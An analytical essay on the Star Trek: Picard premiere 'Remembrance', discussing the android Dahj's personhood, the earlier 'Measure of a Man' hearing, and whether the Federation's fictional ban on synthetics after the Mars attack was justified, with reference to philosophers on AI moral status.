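# Star Trek: Picard's "Remembrance": Dahj and the ban on synthetics

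## What happens in "Remembrance"

"Remembrance" is the first episode of *Star Trek: Picard*, an American science-fiction series that began on the streaming service CBS All Access on 23 January 2020. Hanelle Culpepper directed it. Akiva Goldsman and James Duff wrote the script, from a story they devised with Michael Chabon, Kirsten Beyer and Alex Kurtzman. The episode brings back Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain Patrick Stewart played in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) and four films. It is set in 2399, when Picard is in his nineties and retired.

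In Star Trek, Earth belongs to the Federation, a union of planets that prides itself on tolerance and on helping those in need. Starfleet is its exploration and defence service. Picard commanded the Starfleet ship *Enterprise* and later became an admiral. One of his officers, Data (Brent Spiner), was an android, a machine in human form, who painted, played poker and wanted to understand the humans around him. In the film *Nemesis* (2002), Data sent Picard to safety from an enemy warship, then died destroying it. Twenty years later, Picard still dreams about him.

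The Romulans had been enemies of the Federation for centuries when they learned that their sun was about to explode. The explosion comes from the 2009 film *Star Trek*, and the new series deals with its consequences. The characters call any artificial being with a body a synthetic, or synth, including officers like Data and the android labourers who worked in the shipyards on Mars.

### The dream and the attack in Boston

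The episode opens with a dream in which Picard, old and in civilian clothes, plays poker with Data aboard the *Enterprise*. Picard admits he is stalling over his tea because he doesn't want the game to end. Data lays down five queens, though a standard deck has only four. Then Mars fills the window, catches fire and explodes, and Picard wakes up in his bedroom in France. The dream introduces the two losses that drive the story, Data and Mars, before the episode explains either.

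In Boston, a young woman named Dahj (Isa Briones) is celebrating with her boyfriend because the Daystrom Institute, the Federation's foremost research centre, has just offered her a place to work on artificial intelligence. Three masked figures materialise in the flat, kill the boyfriend with a thrown knife and ask Dahj where she is from and where "the rest of you" are. She has no idea what they mean. Metawitches' *Star Trek* (2020), a scene-by-scene recap with much of the dialogue, records that the attackers remark that she has not activated yet and pull a bag over her head to take her away. This activates her, and she kills all three without being able to see them.

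The attackers call this sudden release of strength, speed and fighting skill, which Dahj did not know she had, "activation". Metawitches raises the possibility that they meant to provoke it. They probably did not, since one of them shouts a warning just before she hits him. Afterward, Dahj sees in her mind the face of an old man she has never met.

Jean-Luc Picard lives on his family's vineyard with a pit bull called Number One and two Romulans, Laris and Zhaban, who keep house and worry about whether he is eating. He has spent his retirement writing history books. One morning he is about to give a television interview to mark the anniversary of the explosion that destroyed the Romulan homeworld. He has avoided such interviews until now, and Zhaban assures him that the interviewer has agreed not to ask why he left Starfleet.

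### The interview

The interviewer, Richter (Merrin Dungey), begins with compliments. When the Romulans asked for help, Picard gave up command of the *Enterprise* to lead a rescue fleet of 10,000 ferries, meant to carry 900 million people out of range of the dying star. Richter compares the rescue to the building of the pyramids. TV Tropes' *Dunkirk, not the pyramids* describes a clip in which Picard objects to the comparison. He sees the pyramids as monuments to the vanity of kings and considers Dunkirk, the French port from which ships and small boats evacuated Allied soldiers in 1940, a better parallel. Richter nods, but it is fairly clear that she doesn't recognize the name.

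She is mainly interested in the cost, and asks why Picard pressed the Federation to spend so much on its oldest enemy. He answers that millions of lives were at stake. "Romulan lives," she says. "No," he says. "Lives." In *Star Trek*, a ranking of Picard's best speeches, Ferrick interprets the correction as a refusal to let a label make people count for less, which seems right. Picard simply rejects her adjective, though he could have argued that Romulans had changed or that a grateful neighbour is worth having.

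Richter then turns to the attack on Mars, though Picard objects that they had come to talk about the supernova. She reminds viewers that a group of synthetics lowered the planet's shields and turned its own defence network against it. They wiped out the rescue fleet and the Utopia Planitia shipyards, and ignited the atmosphere, which is still burning. The attack killed 92,143 people, and the Federation responded by banning synthetics. Picard confirms each point. He adds that nobody knows why the synthetics did it, and says, "I believe the subsequent decision to ban synthetic life-forms was a mistake."

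That sentence is the first criticism of the ban in the series, and Picard gives no reason for it. Richter doesn't ask for one. She asks whether he ever lost faith in Data, as though his opinion of the law must depend on his fondness for one android. "Never," he says. She then asks what he did lose faith in and why he really quit Starfleet, the subject she had promised to leave alone.

On the live broadcast, Picard mutters, "Because it was no longer Starfleet," then repeats it at full volume. TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices, quotes the outburst at length. He says Starfleet "slunk from its duties" while the galaxy was burying its dead, and that calling off the rescue and abandoning people it had sworn to save was dishonourable and "downright criminal". He tells Richter that she is a stranger to history and war, points out that she has no idea what Dunkirk was,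 and walks off the set.

Picard considers the ban a mistake, but he calls only the abandonment of the Romulans criminal, and he gives that as his reason for leaving. Early accounts tend to treat the two complaints alike. Den of Geek's *Star Trek* describes the resignation as seemingly a protest against both decisions, and StarTrek.com's *RECAP* applies the word "criminal" to both.

Published accounts also disagree about the dates. StarTrek.com calls the occasion the 20th anniversary of the supernova, while Gizmodo Australia's review calls it the tenth. By TV Tropes's dating, the sun exploded in 2387 and the series opens in 2399, twelve years later. The 14 years in the synopsis on TrekCore's *1.01*, a fan site's page for the episode, are counted from Picard's retirement, which followed the attack on Mars in 2385.

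The attack therefore came about two years before the supernova. Reactor's *Back to the Future* (2020), a review by the novelist Keith DeCandido, reverses the order, which is an easy mistake to make from the interview alone. The fourth episode settles the question. It opens with a flashback of 14 years, in which the relocation is still going on when the news from Mars arrives, as Jammer's Reviews' *Star Trek* recounts. The order matters to Picard's charge because when Starfleet gave up, the star had not yet exploded and the people it had promised to move were alive and waiting.

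With the rescue fleet gone, the podcaster Collings doubts that Starfleet's remaining ships could have carried all the Romulans, since it would otherwise not have been building new ones. But he thinks they could surely have carried some. Picard's anger makes most sense on that reading, because he condemns the decision to stop trying. Collings finds it harder to believe that the Federation would ever have hesitated to save a whole species, especially one that had fought on its side in a recent war. Gizmodo Australia finds the same hesitation chilling and treats Richter as representative of the Federation at large. Richter is only one journalist, so the cancelled rescue is much better evidence of the Federation's mood.

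### Dahj and the painting

Dahj is wandering through Boston in the rain when she sees the interview on a public screen and recognises Picard from her vision. She travels to the vineyard. Picard has never seen her before, but he takes her in, has her wounds treated, gives her tea and listens. She tells him about the killings and about a feeling, like lightning seeking the ground, that she would be safe with him. He notices her necklace, a pendant of two interlocking rings that her father gave her. By morning she has left, afraid that her pursuers will endanger the household.

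That night Picard dreams of Data again. Data stands at an easel among the vines, painting a woman in a hooded cloak on a stormy shore. Her face is unfinished. Data holds out the brush, Picard says he doesn't know how to finish the picture, and Data tells him that he does. Picard wakes at his desk and looks up at a painting on his wall of the same woman with her face turned away.

Picard keeps a second version of the painting in the Starfleet archive in San Francisco, in a vault that only he can open, along with model ships and a children's banner from his days on the *Enterprise*. In this version the woman looks straight at the viewer, and she has Dahj's face. The archive's holographic guide confirms that Data painted both and that the title is *Daughter*. *Observations in PIC*, Hillebrand and Schneider's catalogue of the episode's props and visual details, dates both canvases to about 2369.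 They are therefore some thirty years old, older than Dahj appears to be, so Data can't have based such an exact likeness on meeting her, and somebody must have made her to match the picture.

Dahj meanwhile has reached Paris, where she calls her mother for comfort. Her mother tells her to go back to Picard, though Dahj hasn't mentioned him. Her mother brushes this aside and urges her to concentrate, and Dahj finds herself searching Starfleet's records faster than any human could. Her mother's image flickers during the call, which TV Tropes takes as a hint that she isn't real either.

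Dahj catches up with Picard outside the archive. He tells her about Data and the painting, and that she may be a synthetic. She is horrified, and he promises not to leave her. Then she hears more attackers coming and pulls him, out of breath, up a staircase to the roof. She fights well, but this second team can transport in and out at will. She breaks one man's helmet and finds a Romulan underneath. A wounded attacker spits a corrosive liquid over her and the weapon she has taken. The weapon overloads, and the explosion kills her and throws Picard clear.

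Picard wakes at home. Laris and Zhaban tell him that the security recordings show him running across the roof alone, with no trace of Dahj or her killers. He is ashamed of more than failing to save Dahj. He tells them that he has spent years nursing his offended dignity, and says, "I haven't been living. I've been waiting to die."

### The laboratory and the twin

With no body or recording as evidence, Picard goes to the Daystrom Institute in Okinawa and asks Dr Agnes Jurati (Alison Pill) whether anyone could make a sentient android out of flesh and blood. She laughs, then sees that he is serious. She explains that her colleagues had come close to making a flesh-and-blood body before the ban, but that a sentient mind to put in it was still a thousand years away. She shows him the laboratory, a long room of empty desks. The synthetics that attacked Mars came from this laboratory, and the law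 now limits her to theoretical work.

Jurati also opens a drawer containing the dismantled parts of B-4, an earlier and simpler android of the same design as Data. Data copied his memories into B-4 shortly before he died, and *Nemesis* ended by hinting that something of him might survive there. Jurati explains that B-4 was too crude a copy and that almost everything was lost. Researchers who wanted to build a mind like Data's needed his own brain to start from, and it was destroyed when he died.

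Then Picard shows Jurati the necklace, and her manner changes. Its two rings symbolize fractal neuronic cloning, an idea of Bruce Maddox, the scientist who recruited her and who disappeared after the ban. Maddox believed that one of Data's artificial neurons could be used to reconstruct his entire code, perhaps even his memories. If he succeeded, some essence of Data was alive in Dahj, though Jurati says she couldn't know without examining her, which is no longer possible. The method produces androids in pairs, so Dahj had a twin.

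The last scene introduces Dahj's twin, Dr Soji Asha (also played by Briones), whom Picard has not yet found. She works at what a caption calls a Romulan reclamation site in deep space. A young Romulan named Narek introduces himself, admires her necklace, which matches her sister's, and mentions a brother he lost the year before. She sympathizes, evidently unaware of what she is or that Romulans have just killed her sister. The camera draws back to reveal that the site is a derelict cube-shaped ship of the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings who absorb other peoples by force and once absorbed Picard.

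Early reviews were mostly warm. The A.V. Club praised the exchange about Romulan lives but found the episode a little too methodical. Den of Geek gave it four stars out of five but thought Dahj was thinly drawn. In Reactor, DeCandido called it "a good pilot" but found the interview over-constructed and thought Picard connected a painting to an android rather too quickly.

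## Dahj and the question of whether a synthetic is a person

Picard reacts to Dahj's death as anyone would to a murder. He cries out as she dies, and when he wakes he is ashamed that he failed to protect her. Nobody in "Remembrance" argues that she was a person, meaning a being whose interests and rights count as a human being's do. The story takes that for granted, but the argument behind it is short:

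1. A being that feels and is aware of itself has a person's claims, whatever its body consists of.
2. Dahj feels and is aware of herself.
3. Therefore the Romulans who killed Dahj killed a person.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The writers work hardest to support the second premise. Dahj screams when the knife hits her boyfriend, and once the attackers are dead she weeps over his body. StarTrek.com's *RECAP* notes that she has no idea how or why she fought them off. When Picard suggests that she may be a synthetic, she panics because, according to TV Tropes, she thinks of synthetics, and now of herself, as killing machines. She could hardly fear herself in this way without some idea of who she is.

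Dahj insists that she must be human because she remembers growing up. In her memory, her father studied alien plants, filled the house with orchids and named one after her. Picard replies that the memory is hers and that nobody can take it away. TV Tropes' *Heartwarming / Star Trek* quotes what he tells her about Data: if he is right, her father was a man who was "all meaning, all courage", and she should try to be like him.

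All of this is behaviour, and a machine that imitated feelings without having any might behave the same way. Nothing in the episode rules this out. Viewers have no better evidence that Picard has feelings, and people have no better evidence about one another. But Dahj's maker designed her to pass for human, so her human reactions are somewhat weaker evidence of feeling than the same reactions would be in someone who wasn't designed.

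The first premise gets much less support. TV Obsessive, a television criticism site, points out that Star Trek has never limited personhood to humans. Something like sentience or self-determination therefore seems the likelier basis for it. Dahj's boyfriend was an alien, and the episode doesn't suggest that his murder matters less because of that. But he was a living creature with parents, and the premise also has to cover beings that somebody built.

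Picard's kindness to Dahj doesn't settle the matter either. When he first takes her in, he assumes she is human. By the time he suspects she is synthetic, he also believes she is Data's daughter, and he tells her this makes her dear to him. The episode never shows him with a synthetic who has no connection to Data.

### How Maddox made her

The premiere explains only part of what Dahj is. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia that draws on the later episodes, Bruce Maddox built her and Soji around 2396 on a remote planet called Coppelius. He worked with Altan Soong, whose father had built Data. In The Ready Room, the official companion programme, the series' makers explain that the fractal neuronic cloning used a neuron of Data's, which Maddox had smuggled out of the Daystrom Institute on the day of the ban. One of the makers adds that they invented the cloning process.

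The twins' bodies are mostly flesh and blood, but TV Tropes lists Dahj as having a positronic brain, Star Trek's term for an artificial brain like Data's. When Jurati later meets Soji, she marvels that Soji eats, sleeps and has birthmarks. Dahj and Soji look entirely human, unlike the other synthetics on Coppelius, who have golden skin and yellow eyes.

Dahj and Soji look human because Maddox made them as spies. To learn the truth about the attack on Mars and the ban that followed, he sent Soji to the Borg cube and Dahj to Boston, with the Daystrom Institute as her next step. To make their cover perfect, he programmed them to forget what they were and gave them a human past, including a childhood in Seattle and the father with the orchids. For Soji he also forged diaries, photographs and a stuffed toy. In the sixth episode she scans these items and finds they are all about 37 months old.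 Dahj looked like a grown woman, but she was therefore about three when she died.

The mother is also a program. Soji calls hers every night, and every call lasts exactly seventy seconds because Soji falls asleep. According to TV Tropes, when Soji jabs herself one night to stay awake, "Mom" repeats the command and Soji passes out anyway. Dahj's call from Paris seems to work the same way, since the mother's tone appears to compel her to go back to Picard. Maddox probably also gave Dahj the feeling that she would be safe with Picard, as a precaution in case she ran into serious trouble.

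### False memories and hidden commands

Dahj argues that she must be human because she remembers a childhood, but this argument fails once the childhood turns out to be invented. That shows only that she is wrong about her origins, and a human with false memories would still be a person. She really was in the flat in Boston, and her grief for her boyfriend doesn't depend on whether her childhood memories, such as having an orchid named after her, are true.

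In the sixth episode, Narek draws the opposite conclusion. He has been courting Soji to find the planet she came from, and he guides her through a meditation in which she sees herself as a wooden doll on a workbench. He tells her this means she is "not real", locks her in and floods the room with radioactive mist. Soji half believes him. In the next episode, as Women at Warp's *Picard Recap* relates, she is upset that everything she thought was real was fake, and Picard answers, "Not Dahj, Dahj was real." This is a better answer than the one he gave Dahj, because Soji did have a sister, whom Romulans killed. Telling Dahj that a false memory belonged to her was kind, but it didn't make the memory any truer.

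Hidden commands are more troubling, because many accounts of personhood give weight to running one's own life. The law-review article *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011) proposes that an artefact asking for legal personhood should receive it if it has three capacities, none of which depends on what it is made from. It must be able to interact with its surroundings and to think and communicate in complex ways. It must have a sense of self and care about achieving its own plan for its life. It must also be able to live in a community with other persons on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

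Dahj easily meets the first and third criteria, having lived among humans without anyone noticing a difference. Her plan for her life is harder to establish, because Maddox assigned her the job at the Daystrom Institute that she was so happy about. Parents also plant ambitions in their children, but they don't usually hide everything about a child's origins or install a voice that can put the child to sleep.

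Still, Dahj's clearest choice in the episode goes against her programming. Her instincts told her she would be safe with Picard, but after reaching him she leaves because her presence endangers his household, and the mother program has to send her back. The most likely explanation is that she has a will of her own, which suggests that Maddox imposed the commands on a person. The commands may also make her dangerous, but that does not determine whether she is a person.

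### The hearing in "The Measure of a Man"

Star Trek had put Data's status before a court three decades earlier, in "The Measure of a Man", a February 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*. Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign from Starfleet. In DeCandido's 2011 summary, Captain Phillipa Louvois, the local head of Starfleet's legal service, first rules that Data is property. Picard challenges her, and she holds a hearing. She makes William Riker, Picard's first officer, argue the case against his friend Data, which he does by removing Data's hand and then switching him off.

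Maddox tells the court that sentience requires intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. A Physics Forums discussion, *Data and the nature of sentience*, reproduces the exchange that follows. Maddox concedes at once that Data is intelligent, since Data can learn, understand and cope with new situations. He defines self-awareness as being conscious of one's existence and actions. Picard asks Data what he is doing at that moment. Data replies that he is taking part in a hearing to determine his rights and status, and that his right to choose, and perhaps his life, is at stake. Picard then asks what Data would be if he had even a little consciousness, without trying to prove that he has any, and nobody in the room can answer.

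Louvois's ruling is narrower than its reputation. She finds that Data is not property and has the freedom to choose, so Maddox can't dismantle him without his consent. But she considers herself unqualified to decide whether he is a person, as the StarTrek.com article *The Legal Standing of New Life* makes clear. She doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one herself, but says she must give him "the freedom to explore that question himself," in a passage quoted in Trekkie Feminist's *The Measure of a Man*. Trekkie Feminist notices that Louvois calls Data "it" until she rules, then switches to "he", which may reveal more about her opinion than the judgment does.

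K.S. McKenzie, in *Star Trek Has Always Advocated For Choice*, reads Louvois's decision as a precedent that would spare later androids the indignity of a trial. Picard wanted her to set such a precedent, but she ruled only on Data. He had told her that Maddox or someone like him would eventually succeed in replicating Data, and that her decision could condemn every later android to slavery.

Dahj is the success Picard predicted, and she would do well on Maddox's three tests. Her one weakness is self-awareness. Unlike Data, she is wrong about what she is, and in her first fight she isn't conscious of her actions in the way Maddox's definition requires. That lapse shouldn't count for much, since people also act on reflex, and she knows what she has done a moment later.

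Scholars who write about rights for artificial beings occasionally refer to Star Trek. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched the full text of 270 publications on the subject and found "Star Trek" in 23 of them, or 8.5 per cent. The name of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov appeared in 71. Harris didn't check the matches by hand, and adds that Star Trek usually serves only as a familiar example of artificial beings. The Star Trek count covers the whole franchise, so it can't measure the influence of "Remembrance".

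### Data's first child

"The Offspring" (1990), which aired thirteen months after the hearing, showed that the hearing had secured little for the next android. Data builds a child, Lal, by copying pathways from his own brain into hers. Memory Alpha's *The Offspring (episode)* recounts that Picard, who had defended Data, at first insists that Lal is an invention. He can't see how an android with "the strength of ten men" can be called a child. Deanna Troi, the ship's counsellor, asks why biology should decide the matter.

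Then an admiral arrives to take Lal away for study, and Picard changes sides. He tells the admiral that Data and Lal are living, sentient beings whose rights he helped define, and that he won't let Starfleet order a man to hand over his child. The threat of separation terrifies Lal, and the new emotion overwhelms her brain. She dies telling Data that she loves him.

Troi, whose species can sense emotions, is startled to sense Lal's fear. That is as close as Star Trek can come to looking inside an android's mind. Nobody with Troi's ability meets Dahj, so viewers have to judge her by her behavior. Lal also chose her own appearance from several thousand possibilities, whereas Maddox chose Dahj's.

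### Whether she has to look human

The most serious objection to the episode's argument rests on Dahj's appearance. Rebecca Rosen, in a 2021 essay for the health-humanities site Synapsis, contends that Star Trek celebrates artificial life while treating personhood as something biological that one can read from a body. B-4, the android in Jurati's drawer, is a good example. Rosen likens him to a plate in an old anatomy book, a set of parts arranged for viewing. The scene seems oddly calm about him. In a 1989 episode, Maddox's plan to take an android apart was an outrage, and a court had to stop it. Here somebody has done it to a simpler android, and neither Picard nor Jurati asks whether it wronged him.

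Rosen's other main example comes from the end of the season, when Soji nearly summons a race of advanced synthetics that turn out to be snakelike and faceless. According to Rosen, Soji changes her mind partly because of Picard's appeals and partly because she sees nothing of herself in the creatures. This example is weaker evidence, because the creatures are coming to exterminate all organic life, which would be a reason to turn them away whatever they looked like.

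Abigail Nussbaum (2020) argues in *One More Adventure* that the series tells viewers Soji has some of Data's personality and memories but never shows this on screen. In Nussbaum's view, Soji's styling recalls Lal, but she has none of Lal's strangeness, naivety or depth of emotion, and is "a generic human" whom Romulans want to kill and Picard wants to protect. Much the same applies to Dahj, who has even less time to develop a distinct personality.

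Isa Briones's interviews suggest that this was largely deliberate. She recalls in The Ready Room that the producers told her, "She needs to appear human, so just be you," though the scripts also occasionally had her tilt her head like Data. She told Inverse that viewers never really saw what Dahj was like because people were hunting her and she spent the episode in a very intense state. She also compared the twins' attempt to balance "two truths" to her own experience as a mixed-race person who has been told she isn't really Asian or isn't really white. The comparison fits the twins' confusion about where they belong better than it fits the dispute over whether they are persons.

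Nussbaum's point is a fair criticism of Dahj as a character, but it would fail as an objection to her personhood, because a generic human is still a person and nobody has to resemble Data to be one. However, a synthetic who seems ordinary in every way is only a weak test of the first premise.

A good reply to both critics is that viewers accept Dahj as a person before they learn what she is. They meet a young woman celebrating a new job and watch her lose someone she loves. Her grief is no different after Picard explains the painting, so anyone who now wants to withdraw their sympathy has to explain why the origin of her brain should matter so much. However, viewers may have sympathized with Dahj because they thought she was human, which her face encouraged them to think.

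Suppose Maddox had put the same mind into a body of bare metal. This Dahj also grieves, dreads being a killer and leaves the vineyard to protect the people in it. If the first premise is true, her claim is just as strong, because the premise depends on feeling and awareness, and she still has both. But she could never have lived unnoticed in Boston under the ban, and many viewers would probably have wanted proof of feelings that they accepted within seconds when Briones played her. Rosen is right about how much a human face affects viewers' sympathy. Their sympathy is therefore poor evidence for the premise, but that doesn't make the premise false.

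Earlier Star Trek stories give mixed evidence on whether a synthetic must look human to be treated as a person. Picard defends Data, whose pale skin and yellow eyes mark him as artificial but who still has a human shape. In an early episode, according to Memory Alpha, his friend Geordi La Forge guesses that Data's maker chose that shape "to make it easier for Humans to relate to you." Picard denied that Lal was a child when she was a blank, sexless figure, and defended her after she had taken the form of a young woman. But he had already rebuked Data for offering to switch off the blank figure, and Troi had taken its side.

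The closest comparison in *Star Trek: Picard* is Sutra, a golden-skinned synthetic from Coppelius who has the same face as Dahj and is also played by Briones. Sutra wants to call in the exterminators, and Briones recalls people on the set telling her that they were scared of her in the part. The comparison is imperfect because Sutra has a different mind and a murdered sister to avenge, but it does little to defend the series against Rosen's charge. The best counterexample is "The Quality of Life", a 1992 episode of *The Next Generation* in which Data concludes that a group of small, faceless repair machines are probably alive.

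## The ban on synthetics and whether it is justified

Picard calls the ban a mistake without explaining why. Whether he is right depends on what the Federation banned. A ban on synthetics can cover research, such as designing an artificial brain, or the manufacture of working androids. It can also cover existing androids, which somebody would then have to switch off or dismantle. A person could support a halt to building androids and still be appalled by the destruction of existing ones.

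### What the law forbids

"Remembrance" is clear about the ban only as it applies to research and manufacture. According to Metawitches, Jurati tells Picard that her institute may do theoretical work but may not create anything real, and that making any kind of synthetic violates a galactic treaty. Some research is therefore still legal, but manufacture is illegal even beyond the Federation. Nobody in the episode names the powers that signed the treaty.

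The premiere doesn't make clear what happened to the androids already working in 2385. Richter mentions "a ban on synthetics" and Picard a decision to ban "synthetic life-forms". Either phrase could mean that nobody may build them or that none may exist. *Ten things we learned from Remembrance*, on the fan blog Trekking with Dennis, takes the ban as proof that the rogue synthetics "are no more", but this is an inference. B-4's dismantled body seems to support this inference, but TV Tropes attributes his disassembly to the failure of Data's attempt to live on in him, not to the ban.

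The harsher reading relies on later episodes. Memory Alpha's *Mechanical life* states that the Federation banned the creation of synthetics, dismantled all operating androids and halted all research, and cites the third episode alongside the premiere. "All research" can't be quite right, since Jurati still has a research job. The ban lasted about fourteen years, until the Federation repealed it in 2399 after Picard proved that outsiders had hijacked the synthetic workers on Mars.

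The difference between banning the manufacture of androids and banning their existence would matter most on a world full of them. *Synthetic Diplomacy*, Bennett's scenario for the role-playing game *Star Trek Adventures*, is set on such a planet, which is negotiating to join the Federation when the ban takes effect. To become a member, the planet would have to close its factories if the law forbids only manufacture, but destroy some of its own inhabitants if the law forbids androids to exist.

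### The case for a halt

Nobody in the premiere defends the ban, but a reasonable defence is available:

1. Synthetic workers killed more than 92,000 people in one attack.
2. Nobody knows why they did it.
3. Until somebody finds out, nobody can offer any assurance that other synthetics won't do the same.
4. A society should stop using a technology that might kill on that scale until it has such an assurance.
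5. Therefore the Federation should halt synthetics.

The fourth premise matches how people treat other dangerous machines. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without having to prove that the remaining planes would crash. American regulators let the model fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the plane's software.

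However, the regulators grounded one model, and everyone understood that it could return when the fault was fixed. The synth ban covers every design, and nobody in the premiere mentions a condition for ending it. The Federation justified the ban on the grounds that it did not know what went wrong with the Mars workers, but the ban also emptied the laboratory that had produced them and was probably best placed to find out.

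The second premise is also weaker than it looks. According to Memory Alpha, the official conclusion blamed a "fatal code error" in the operating system of the A500, the model that worked on Mars. Picard evidently doesn't accept this, because in 2399 he still says nobody knows the cause. If officials believed the fault lay in one operating system, they had little reason to outlaw androids that didn't use it. If they doubted that finding, a wider halt made more sense, but they should have kept investigating. Metawitches thought after the premiere that nobody had ever investigated the attack properly.

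Sabotage was an obvious possibility. Nussbaum, in *One More Adventure*, asks why the Federation would assume that the synthetics had gone crazy when hacking was far more plausible. Metawitches wondered after a single episode whether Romulans were behind the attack. Within the story, Picard's former deputy Raffi Musiker correctly believes that the synthetics were set up, but her determination to prove it ruins her relationship with her son.

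Even if the A500s were sabotaged, the Federation had good reason to stop making them until it could secure them, because a worker that an enemy can turn into a killer is dangerous even if it is blameless. But sabotage would remove any reason to think synthetics are unusually treacherous. The Federation did not ban defence networks, although the attack also turned Mars's own network against the planet.

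### Androids who had done nothing

The argument for a halt supports ending production much better than it supports dismantling existing androids, because only an android that already exists has anything to lose. To justify destroying them, the Federation would also have to show that each remaining android was so likely to kill that no milder measure would keep people safe. Not knowing why other androids killed isn't enough to show that.

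Milder measures were probably available. Data had an off switch, which Riker used in front of the court in "The Measure of a Man". If the other androids had one too, the Federation could have switched them off, stored them and revived them once it understood the attack. This would still have been imprisonment without charge if the androids had the same moral claims as a person, but the Federation could have reversed it.

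The A500s may have had no feelings, in which case dismantling them wronged nobody. However, Memory Alpha's summary mentions no exception for androids like Data. A Starfleet court had ruled that Data could refuse disassembly, but if he had survived *Nemesis*, the ban would apparently have required it.

A defender of the ban could point to the end of the season, when Soji and the other synthetics on Coppelius nearly summon a power that would exterminate organic life. Nussbaum complains that this choice seems to prove the bigots right. The synthetics have some excuse, since a Romulan fleet is coming to destroy them. Picard offers to evacuate them and plead for them with the Federation, but Altan Soong reminds them that the Federation ignored Picard when he opposed the ban, so the ban had helped make his offer hard to trust. Even so, as Nussbaum argues, evacuation was plainly better than killing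 everyone else in the galaxy. The episode is good evidence that synthetics, like humans, can be dangerous when threatened, but that is a poor reason to threaten them.

### Why holograms stayed legal

Star Trek has another kind of artificial mind in the hologram, a computer program that projects a body of light and force. The Doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001) began as an emergency medical program and became as self-aware as Data. In "Remembrance", a hologram works openly as the guide at the Starfleet archive, a public building. TV Tropes concludes that the premiere leaves it unclear whether the ban covers minds like the Doctor's, which is fair because the guide shows no sign of self-awareness. Later episodes make it hard to deny that holograms are exempt. Rios, the pilot Picard hires, flies with five talkative holograms who all look like him, and nobody suggests that he is breaking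 the law.

Nussbaum finds the distinction between androids and self-aware holograms "positively arcane". A TV Tropes contributor gives a practical reason for it, though not explicitly to defend the ban. Holograms can only go where projectors have been installed, while a synthetic can walk anywhere. The Doctor has a portable projector, but the contributor assumes that the Federation still can't copy it.

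The synthetic workers on Mars did most of the damage by lowering the planet's shields and taking over its defence network. A program with the right access could have done both without a body, so the danger of synthetics' bodies does not justify the ban. If the Federation feared artificial minds in general, it should have worried about holograms too, and if it feared only the A500, it did not need to ban every other android.

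### What the ban cost

The ban also failed to stop the most advanced work. Bruce Maddox left Federation space soon afterwards and secretly kept working until he built Dahj and Soji. Researchers working legally fell so far behind that, some three years later, Jurati still thinks sentient androids are a thousand years away.

The ban kept androids out of ordinary life on Earth, but it also moved Maddox's research from an institute full of colleagues to a remote planet where he answered to almost nobody. A review board might have objected to giving two new people false childhoods and a "mother" who could put them to sleep. For anyone who wants strict control over the making of artificial minds, this counts against the ban, because the work continued in secret, where the Federation had no control over it.

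In "Nepenthe", the seventh episode, the ban harms someone who had nothing to do with androids. Picard and Soji take refuge with Riker and Troi, whose son Thad has died of a rare disease. Doctors could have cured him by growing his infected cells in an active positronic matrix, the technology that brains like Data's depend on. By the time he fell ill, no active matrices remained and nobody was allowed to develop new ones.

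Thad's death shows that the law was badly drafted, but it isn't enough to show that the ban was wrong, since preventing another Mars might be worth losing some treatments. His doctors needed a piece of equipment and, as far as the episode explains the cure, didn't need a new mind to go with it. A medical exemption might have saved him without putting any androids back to work. The lack of any active matrix also fits the claim that the Federation shut down existing androids as well as halting production.

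The series gives viewers strong grounds to object to the ban, but hardly any of its characters do, and they show surprisingly little anger about it. Nussbaum observes that even Riker and Troi don't seem particularly bothered, and that Jurati resents the ban mainly because it deprived her of a career.

### Whether earlier disasters explain it

Some fans find the ban hard to believe. The Federation had lived with Data for decades, and outlawing his kind for fourteen years because of one attack seems out of character. One theory on Star Trek discussion boards is that earlier disasters, shown in two animated series, contributed to the ban. In *Lower Decks*, three crewless Texas-class starships run by artificial intelligence attack Starfleet in 2381. In *Prodigy*, a hostile program called the Living Construct spreads through a Starfleet armada in 2384 and makes the ships fire on one another. The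 attack on Mars follows a year later. On this theory, the public had seen three such catastrophes in about four years and had lost patience.

The theory fits the chronology of the stories, but the writers of "Remembrance" can't have had it in mind. *Lower Decks* began in August 2020, seven months after the premiere, and the Texas-class ships rebelled in an episode of October 2022. The *Prodigy* story is equally late. *The Chase Is On as Star Trek* (2022), a review published that November, describes the young crew still heading for Starfleet, unaware that their ship carries "a Trojan horse". Later writers may have been setting up the ban, or the stories may line up by coincidence.

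*One More Adventure* suggests a background that was already available in 2020. The Federation had just come through a long and destructive war, the attack on Mars was close to home, and people suddenly feared enemies among their neighbours. Nussbaum finds it quite believable that such a society would turn inward. This explanation requires no further disasters and is probably closer to what the series' makers intended.

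The theory explains the ban better than it justifies it. Neither of the earlier disasters involved an android. If they had shaped the law, one would expect it to deal first with self-flying warships and hostile software, and the exemption for holograms would be even stranger. WhatCulture's *10 Modern Star Trek Plots That Are The Same* jokingly asks whether Starfleet has any firewalls on its ships, and securing the ships is a better lesson to draw from the *Prodigy* attack than banning synthetics. The fan who set out the theory concedes that the ban was an overreaction. Another replied that Mars alone could justify suspending research, but that banning the synthetics themselves had never seemed right.

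### Protecting the synthetics themselves

These arguments all concern the safety of everyone except the synthetics. Another reason not to build synthetics is that their makers might wrong them, but nobody in the episode considers this.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel provides the basis for defending the ban in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023). Schwitzgebel calls a system's personhood debatable if, for all anyone knows, it might be a person or might fall far short of one. The creators of such a system face two bad options. If they give it full rights, they may sacrifice real human interests for a thing that has no interests worth the sacrifice. For example, a rescue crew might let one human die to save two androids that felt nothing. If the creators refuse it rights, they may be enslaving or killing persons, perhaps in very large numbers. Granting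 it half the rights doesn't solve the problem, because that would still be a grave injustice if the system is a person.

The easiest solution is not to create the system. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed that designers avoid making AI systems when it is unclear whether the systems would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Thomas Metzinger goes further in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), which calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that people could create suffering on a huge scale before they knew how to recognize it.

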